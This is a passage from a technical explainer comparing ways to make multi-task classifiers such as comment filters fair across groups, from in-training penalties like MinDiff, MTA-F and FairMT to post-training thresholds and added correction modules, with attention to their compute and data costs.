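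In the comment filter, for example, suppose a representation lets one head detect toxicity perfectly. Among 1,000 non-insulting baseline comments, 50 are toxic, and among 1,000 non-insulting comments from a group, 100 are. If someone used the toxicity head for the insult task, its false positive rate would be 5% for the baseline and 10% for the group. The representation therefore permits an unfair insult classifier, even though it also permits a perfect one.

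No sensible developer would swap the heads, but the theorem covers every possible head, including one built to discriminate. It therefore matters most to a data owner who shares representations with strangers. A team that trains its own heads for accuracy runs a smaller risk but has no guarantee.

Lechner and colleagues also show that a classifier that is fair in one population can be unfair in another. For any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer, they construct a population in which it badly violates demographic parity, made up of people from one group who get a yes and people from the other who get a no. Real changes are milder, but the mix of loan applicants does differ between branches, as does the mix of comments between forums. A team that reuses a corrected representation therefore has to measure fairness again in each new setting.

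### Correcting only the acceptable comments

Shen and colleagues' penalty compares all members of each group, so it has the same drawback as demographic parity when one group has more positive labels. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares groups within each class, for example only the acceptable comments in each group. It measures dependence by distance covariance, which is zero only if group and representation are independent. Its estimate within a class is unbiased, unlike the MMD formula in MinDiff, but needs at least four examples of that class.

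They train the shared layers together with one head and then ask how unfair a replacement head could be. For acceptable comments, the difference in average score between the groups is at most

$$\frac{M}{2p(1-p)}\sqrt{D_0}$$

D₀ is the distance covariance among acceptable comments, p is the group's share of those comments, and M limits how sharply the head can respond to small differences in the representation. A sharper head can turn a small remaining difference into a large gap. The same D₀ allows a gap almost 13 times as large for a group with 2% of the acceptable comments as for one with half of them, because distance covariance gives small groups little weight.

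Shi and colleagues' method ranked first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons of accuracy and fairness across tabular, text and image data, and most of the improvement remained when they replaced the head. But the new head predicted the same label as the original. Different tasks have different acceptable examples, so the within-class penalty would ordinarily need a separate version for each task, and the number of penalties would again grow with T.

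In the comment filter, a team could avoid this problem by borrowing the shared examples of task-overconditioning and penalising the representation only on comments that break no rule. If the representations of those comments had the same distribution in the group and the baseline, so would the full set of scores from all the heads. The heads' errors would then overlap equally often in both populations, and the whole filter would have the same false positive rate in each. Separate penalties on each score can't ensure equal rates for the whole filter. One penalty per group would be enough for any number of tasks.

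A representation of 64 numbers can differ between groups in many more ways than a single score can, and 32 examples from each population are too few to measure those differences well. Shi and colleagues tested the idea with only one label, so their results don't show whether it would work for a hundred heads.

### Splitting the correction between shared layers and heads

Yuyan Wang and colleagues keep a penalty for each task but divide it between the parts of the network. Their method, MTA-F (multi-task-aware fairness), starts from the idea that some examples matter to one task's fairness only. With two tasks, toxicity and insult, a toxic comment that isn't an insult can be a false positive for the insult task but not for the toxicity task. MTA-F therefore uses two penalties for each task:

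1. It computes the penalty on examples that are negative for this task and positive for every other task, and uses it to adjust only the task's head.
2. It computes the penalty on all examples that are negative for this task, subtracts the first penalty, and uses the remainder to adjust only the shared layers.

To compare models across tasks, the researchers divide each task's FPR gap by the gap of a model trained on that task alone without correction, and average the results:

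$$\mathrm{ARFG}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{FPR gap}_t}{\text{single-task FPR gap}_t}$$

They call this the average relative fairness gap, and define the average relative error (ARE) in the same way. Plain averages can hide differences in relative improvement. If two single-task models have errors of 0.40 and 0.04, lowering the first to 0.38 or the second to 0.02 gives the same average of 0.21. The ARE is 0.975 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, because halving an error is a larger relative improvement than cutting it by 5%.

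They tested MTA-F on three datasets with two tasks each, comparing men and women. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Measure | No penalty | Ordinary penalty per task | MTA-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ARFG | 0.344 | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| | ARE | 1.104 | 1.103 | 1.082 |
| German credit | ARFG | 0.134 | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| | ARE | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| Law school | ARFG | 0.350 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
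| | ARE | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.973 |

MTA-F was fairest on all three datasets and slightly more accurate, but the reported gaps are probably too optimistic. For each method, the researchers trained 20,000 models with different settings, kept the best trade-offs on the test data, and reported one of them. That favours lucky runs, particularly on the German data, where the test set has only 200 people. It may also explain why training without a penalty seems to cut the gap on Adult by two-thirds, although the averages over 100 runs showed no such improvement. The ranking of the three methods is more believable than the numbers because all three went through the same selection.

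With MTA-F, the number of penalties still rises linearly with the number of tasks, and if there were several groups, each would need its own set. The experiments computed the penalties on the ordinary batch, which avoids the need for extra examples when group labels are plentiful. Scarce labels would be a bigger problem than in standard MinDiff, because the penalty for a head needs comments that break every rule but one. If comments break each rule independently 5% of the time, finding 32 of these takes about 670 comments from a group when there are two tasks and about 13,500 when there are three. Violations often occur together, which reduces the number needed, but with 100 tasks hardly any comment would break 99 of the rules.

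### One constraint for different kinds of task

*FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, December 2025) handles yes-or-no predictions, choices among several classes, and numerical predictions in the same model. It also accepts examples that have labels for only some of the tasks, and masks the missing labels.

For each task, the program finds the group with the best results in the batch, measures how far each other group falls behind, and squares the largest shortfall to get a violation ψ. It compares true and false positive rates for yes-or-no tasks, and average error for numerical tasks. The aim is to improve the groups that are behind without making the best group worse. This requires treating the best group's result as a fixed target, because the shortfall would also shrink if that result got worse.

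FairMT then combines the violations into one constraint with a single multiplier. Each task gets the weight

$$w_t=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\psi_t}{\mu}-\tau\right)$$

where μ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the worst tasks, and τ makes them add up to 1. With violations of 0.04, 0.02 and 0 and μ = 0.04, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Training therefore ignores tasks that are already fair.

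The computationally intensive part is deciding how much each task's ordinary loss should influence the shared layers. The existing method MGDA calculates a separate gradient for every task, then finds the mixture that improves all tasks together. For 29 tasks and shared layers with 11 million weights, it calculates 319 million numbers at each training step. FairMT approximates each gradient by multiplying the final weights of the task's head by how strongly the loss responds to the task's score. It therefore treats tasks whose heads have similar weights as changing the shared layers in similar directions. FairMT needs only a table with one entry for each pair of tasks, or 841 entries for 29 tasks, and solves a small problem with one unknown per task.

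The work for this step grows with the square of the number of tasks, but Hu and colleagues consider it negligible beside the ordinary gradient calculation. Even 1,000 tasks would need only a million entries. This estimate counts operations rather than running time, and the saving is relative to MGDA. MinDiff adds its losses with fixed weights and doesn't need separate gradients, so a team using it would gain nothing from this step.

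FairMT takes its fairness measurements from the ordinary batch, which would help such a team because the number of examples doesn't grow with the number of tasks. It does have to grow with the number of groups, and one of the experiments has seven age groups. Otherwise chance will often decide which group the program picks as the worst, as can happen with the worst-group penalty for medical images.

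### Does removing group information hurt everyone?

Hu and colleagues object that removing group information from the representation also removes features the tasks need, which makes predictions worse for every group. They also point out that the task heads can reintroduce the bias if a method corrects only the shared layers.

The tests of FairMT covered 29 facial attributes in CelebA, 17 tasks about facial expressions and emotions, and nine tasks from Civil Comments. The table gives results for yes-or-no tasks on two of these datasets. The methods LNL and UFaTE reduce group information in the representation. The difference in error rates covers both true and false positives and is given in percentage points.

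| Method | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: difference by gender | Civil Comments: accuracy | Civil Comments: difference by sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA, no fairness correction | 87.7% | 22.5 | 87.1% | 14.3 |
| LNL | 79.7% | 13.6 | 82.6% | 7.6 |
| UFaTE | 75.4% | 12.2 | 80.9% | 6.2 |
| FairMT | 88.1% | 6.4 | 87.7% | 5.5 |

The two methods that remove group information, LNL and UFaTE, lost between 4 and 12 percentage points of accuracy, while FairMT lost none. This supports the objection, but the table shows only one setting for each method instead of a trade-off curve. LNL and UFaTE might have kept more accuracy with a weaker penalty.

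In the experiments on faces, removing most of the information about gender hardly affected predictions of grey hair, blond hair or eyeglasses. The large loss of accuracy came where the label itself depended on gender, so the loss is not inevitable for every task. Comparing groups within each class should reduce it further, because the representation can then keep differences between groups that come only from how common the labels are in each. But Shi and colleagues find that some accuracy loss can remain however much data the developer collects, because the penalty changes which representation is best.

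The objection about heads is harder to answer. No experiment achieves an exact match between the groups' representations, which would leave no differences for a head to magnify. A head that responds sharply to small differences can magnify the ones that remain, so a team that corrects only the shared layers still has to measure the error rates of every head.

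## Is it cheaper to correct predictions after training?

Nearly all the methods so far change how a model learns. A developer can instead correct the predictions of a model that is already trained, which usually takes far less computation. In a very large comparison on census data, this also matched or beat every in-training method. But the simplest version needs group information that many systems lack.

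### A threshold for each group

Suppose the insult classifier flags every comment that scores above 0.5. Among comments that aren't insults, it wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 in the baseline and 40 of 1,000 from a group. The developer sorts the group's 1,000 non-insults by score and finds the score that only 20 of them exceed. If that score is 0.62, the classifier uses a threshold of 0.62 for the group and 0.5 for everyone else, and both false positive rates are 2%. However, the classifier then misses the group's real insults that score between 0.5 and 0.62.

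With 100 tasks and two groups, the developer needs 300 thresholds, one per task for each group and for the baseline. One network can score a comment for all the tasks in a single pass, so scoring 5,000 labelled comments from each group and from the baseline takes 15,000 passes. By comparison, standard MinDiff adds 12,800 examples to every training step. The developer can also reuse the scores to choose new thresholds for a different balance between accuracy and fairness, without training a new model.

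Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because one threshold per group has to match both the true and the false positive rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, let the rates differ by a chosen amount and find the best thresholds with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. In their illustration, allowing a difference of 5 percentage points removed the need for random decisions.

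### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt compared thresholds with other methods on five tasks from a US census survey, such as predicting income and health insurance coverage. Each dataset had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. They ran every task once with the four largest racial groups and once with only two. A sixth dataset, a survey of medical expenditure, had 49,075 records and three groups.

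In each of these 11 experiments, the researchers trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. The fairness methods were two forms of the reductions approach, an in-training method for boosted decision trees called FairGBM, and two methods that change the data. The researchers then took the most accurate model, regardless of fairness, and set thresholds for each group at every level of equalized odds.

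In all 11 experiments, the thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. They also added little time, most of which went to scoring the data. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds. Exponentiated gradient, the form of reductions that retrains a model repeatedly, took about ten times as long to fit as its base model on the income and insurance tasks. But FairGBM, another in-training method, added relatively little time.

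### Comparing models at the same level of fairness

Earlier studies often compared methods that started from different models or allowed different amounts of unfairness. If one resulting model is more accurate and the other is fairer, it isn't obvious which method is better.

Cruz and Hardt compare the two models by *unprocessing* the fairer one, B. They choose new thresholds for each group purely to maximise accuracy, which removes the fairness correction but keeps B's scores. If A is still more accurate than this version of B, A has the better scores. Adjusting A's thresholds can then make it as fair as B, usually with equal or higher accuracy. In their experiments, the ranking of models by unprocessed accuracy stayed the same at every level of fairness.

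Fairness methods may still improve some models. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the model with the most accurate scores was trained with a fairness method, which the researchers then unprocessed. They suggest that some of these methods may have benefited from more computation. The study supports choosing the most accurate scores available and setting thresholds afterwards, but those scores don't always come from ordinary training.

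Hardt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect good results from thresholds. They proved that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, correcting them afterwards is close to the best any method can do. Boosted trees trained on a million census records may well produce scores that close. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, and they note that scores may be further from the true probabilities on smaller datasets. They also didn't test MinDiff, so their study doesn't directly compare thresholds with the method whose training compute multiplies across tasks and groups.

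Correction after training also avoids a problem that Veldanda and colleagues found with MinDiff, a penalty that has nothing to correct when a large network makes no training errors. Developers can choose thresholds on separate validation data, where the network still makes errors. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a fairness toolkit that works this way and cites a medical imaging benchmark in which leading in-training methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

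### When the system doesn't know the group

Google's policy classifier could not use a separate threshold for each group because it lacked most users' demographics. Even when demographics are available, separate thresholds can lead to different decisions on two identical comments that score 0.55, because their authors belong to different groups. This doesn't happen when groups are defined by what a comment mentions, since identical comments then belong to the same group.

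Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, replace known membership with a prediction. For demographic parity, their method flags an item x if

$$\text{score}(x)\ \ge\ \sum_a P(A=a\mid x)\,t_a$$

where t_a is the threshold for group a, and a second model estimates the probability that x belongs to that group. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.62 and a comment has a 75% chance of belonging to the second group, its threshold is 0.59. For equal false positive rates, the second model has to predict the group and the true label together, because only truly negative examples count.

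The result depends on this second model. Xian and Zhao prove that the remaining gap is at most the gap the developer allowed plus a term for the error in the group predictions. The predictions can be uncertain, but their probabilities need to be right on average. If only half of the comments given a 75% chance of belonging to the group actually belong to it, the thresholds will be wrong.

A comment's text usually shows whether it mentions Muslims, so this approach suits the comment filter fairly well. Guessing an author's ethnicity is less reliable and more objectionable. Ţifrea and colleagues say that inferring such attributes is undesirable, both on ethical grounds and because biases in the data can cause harm.

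### A small module trained with MinDiff's penalty

Ţifrea and colleagues' method, FRAPPÉ, doesn't need a known or guessed group at prediction time. It keeps the trained model f fixed and adds a small module T, which uses the same kind of inputs as the model. For a classifier, FRAPPÉ adds the two outputs before converting the sum to a probability. If the model gives a comment 0.4 (a probability of 60%) and the module gives −0.9, the sum is −0.5 and the probability drops to 38%.

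Training the module minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} d\big(f(x)+T(x),\,f(x)\big)+\lambda\,R(f+T)$$

The first term keeps the corrected predictions close to the original ones, where d measures the difference between two predictions. R can be any fairness penalty, including MinDiff's, and is the only term that needs group labels. The first term needs no labels of any kind, so it can use every comment on the forum.

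For one family of models, this is exactly equivalent to training with the penalty from the start. Generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a prediction. Their ordinary loss can be written as

$$L(\theta)=F(\theta)-\theta^{\top}\bar G$$

where θ are the weights, F is a convex function, and Ḡ is an average that contains everything the loss uses from the labels. At the weights θ₀ that minimise this loss, the slope of F equals Ḡ. Ţifrea and colleagues measure the distance from the original model by the Bregman divergence, which is the gap between F and its tangent at θ₀:

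$$D(\theta,\theta_0)=F(\theta)-F(\theta_0)-\bar G^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)=L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)$$

L(θ₀) is a constant, so staying close to the original model and fitting the labels are the same objective. Adding the same penalty to both gives the same best weights at every λ, and therefore the same trade-off curve.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but experiments on them gave similar results. On four datasets with one task each, adding a linear module to a network with three hidden layers produced about the same trade-off curve as training that network with MinDiff.

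### Seven times faster, for a whole curve

On the Adult census data, producing MinDiff's trade-off curve took 85.4 minutes. Producing FRAPPÉ's took 11.7 minutes, including the time to train the original model. Each curve covered eight values of λ with ten runs at each, so MinDiff trained 80 networks, while FRAPPÉ trained one network and 80 small modules.

Most of the time saved therefore comes from reusing the network. A MinDiff run took 64 seconds on average. If the original model took about as long to train, each module took about 8 seconds. A team that already knew the right λ would then have needed about 72 seconds with FRAPPÉ and 64 with MinDiff. For one task and one group, the module mainly speeds up tuning. In a system where MinDiff makes every training step many times slower, the module could save time on a single run too.

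The module is also useful when group labels are scarce. In the earlier test, where only 0.1% of the Adult training records had group labels, Ţifrea and colleagues could limit MinDiff's overfitting by stopping training early, but this left the network too little time to learn the main task. The resulting trade-off was no better than that of a crude baseline that returns an uncorrected model's answer with some probability and the favourable answer otherwise.

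With the same few labels, the module reached a similarly small gap and kept good accuracy. Even without early stopping, it did better than MinDiff with early stopping, because the original model had already learned the task from all the data. This evidence comes from one small dataset.

### When training can do better

Thresholds can only use information already in the scores. Suppose a small model has room for one of two signals. The first is slightly more accurate overall but works badly for one group, and the second works equally well for both. Ordinary training leads the model to use the first, and no threshold can recover what the second would have added. An in-training method could lead it to use the second instead. Xian and Zhao cite constructed examples of this kind, in which correction after training does worse because the model is too limited to learn the true probabilities. Cruz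 and Hardt found no such case among their 11,000 models.

The module in FRAPPÉ can recover some of the missing information because it sees the inputs as well as the score. But in one test on text, MinDiff generally gave a better trade-off than a module trained afterwards with the same penalty. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* reports this test, which used logistic regression trained on PaLM 2's internal representations of public comments.

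This is surprising, because logistic regression is one of the models for which Ţifrea and colleagues prove the two approaches equivalent. One possible reason is the measure of distance between the corrected and original predictions. The proof and the experiment both use a form of KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two predictions, but the loss in the experiment reverses the order used in the proof. They don't discuss this reversal. Imperfect training could also explain the difference.

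Zhang and colleagues prove that their two corrections, one during training and one afterwards, approach the same optimal trade-off as the amount of data grows. In their photograph experiments, correcting after training left less bias in all three versions of the task, but it also lost more accuracy in the hardest version.

A team that can't retrain its model has to correct the predictions. The PaLM 2 study also tested a classifier made by prompting the model to say whether a comment is toxic. Its false positive rate was 1.89 times as high for comments that mention Muslims as for those that mention Christians, and 1.48 times as high for comments that mention Jews. Prompting the model to be as fair as possible still left both rates about 40% higher than the rate for comments that mention Christians. The added module improved fairness with little loss of performance. Without being retrained,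 the module also made a larger version of PaLM 2 fairer, but with a bigger loss of performance.

### Models that developers can only query

Customers of commercial language models can often see only the answers and, at best, the probabilities of a few possible next words. The PaLM 2 module needs those probabilities and a separate model to represent the text. Xian and colleagues use only the language model's answers about the label and the group. They turn the probabilities of those answers into a short list of numbers and train their small classifier on it. They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and three open models.

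For a task with K classes and G groups, the list has K × G numbers when each person belongs to one group. For Adult, the list has 4 numbers, while the original data has 97 columns and the internal representation of the smallest open model has 4,096 numbers. A short list is easier to learn from. In tests on Adult with two open models, the list worked best with fewer than about 1,000 training examples. With more data, its performance levelled off, and first the original columns and then the internal representations did better.

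Leaving out the questions about groups made the trade-off worse in most cases. The exceptions included data on criminal defendants, where race was hard to infer. A classifier trained on the language model's answers identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This approach adds almost nothing to training but makes every prediction more expensive. On public comments, Xian and colleagues needed six queries for each comment, one for toxicity and one for each religion. The comment filter would need seven, for its three tasks and four groups, and a system with 100 tasks and two groups would need 102. These totals assume that every task can reuse the same answers about a comment's groups. If the developer asked about the groups separately for each task, the number of queries would grow with T × G again. The developer could combine several questions in one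 longer prompt, but a forum would still pay for the extra answers on every new comment.

### Does the correction still multiply?

The table shows what grows in each approach. "One shift per group" is explained below, and all the figures are calculated.

| Correction | What grows | 3 tasks, 4 groups | 100 tasks, 2 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for each task | T × (G + 1) thresholds | 15 | 300 |
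| Module with a separate penalty per pair | T × G penalties | 12 | 200 |
| Queries to a closed model | T + G queries per comment | 7 | 102 |
| One shift per group | G numbers | 4 | 2 |

The number of thresholds and penalties still grows with the number of tasks times the number of groups, but each one takes little computation. For example, a linear module with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs has 100,000 weights. Passing all 12,928 examples of a standard MinDiff step through it takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, roughly as many as BERT uses to process one short comment. The developer can run the large network once for each example and store its scores. Sharing examples between tasks, as MinDiff-IO does, would reduce the computation further but would hardly be necessary.

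The amount of labelled data is a tighter limit. If the true false positive rate is 2%, an estimate from 5,000 acceptable comments has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, but an estimate from 100 has a standard error of 1.4 points. Thresholds chosen from only 100 comments would mostly correct for random variation. Combinations of groups make this worse, because a comment that mentions both Black people and women needs either its own threshold or a rule for combining the two groups' thresholds. Xian and Zhao's method accepts overlapping groups, but if it has to protect every combination of attributes, the number of constraints again grows exponentially.

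Setting a separate threshold for each task doesn't guarantee a fair final decision, and neither does using a separate penalty for each. In an example from *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a college admits only students with high predicted scores for both accepting an offer and finishing the degree. Each score has the same distribution in both groups, but all the admitted students come from one group.

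Their method adjusts all the scores together, changing them as little as possible while giving the full set the same distribution in every group. Calculating this exactly takes too much computation, so they use an approximation. They aim for equal distributions over everyone, as in demographic parity, but say the idea extends naturally to equal opportunity. Matching 100 scores jointly would probably require far more examples than matching each one alone.

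If a filter only hides comments, the developer can use a simpler correction and raise all of a group's thresholds by the same amount. In the earlier table of wrongly flagged comments, the filter hid 60 of the group's 1,000 acceptable comments and 30 of the baseline's. If 30 of the group's 60 exceed at least one threshold by more than 0.08, raising all three of the group's thresholds by 0.08 makes the rates equal, however the errors overlap. This correction needs one number per group, regardless of the number of tasks. But the developer must know which group each comment belongs to, and the filter will miss more of that group's real violations, including violations of rules that weren't causing the gap.

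Ţifrea and colleagues propose a method that is similar in principle, treating the whole system as a black box and correcting only its final decision, but they leave testing it to future work. Nobody appears to have tried this on a filter with dozens of rules, or measured how long any correction after training takes as the numbers of tasks and groups grow together.
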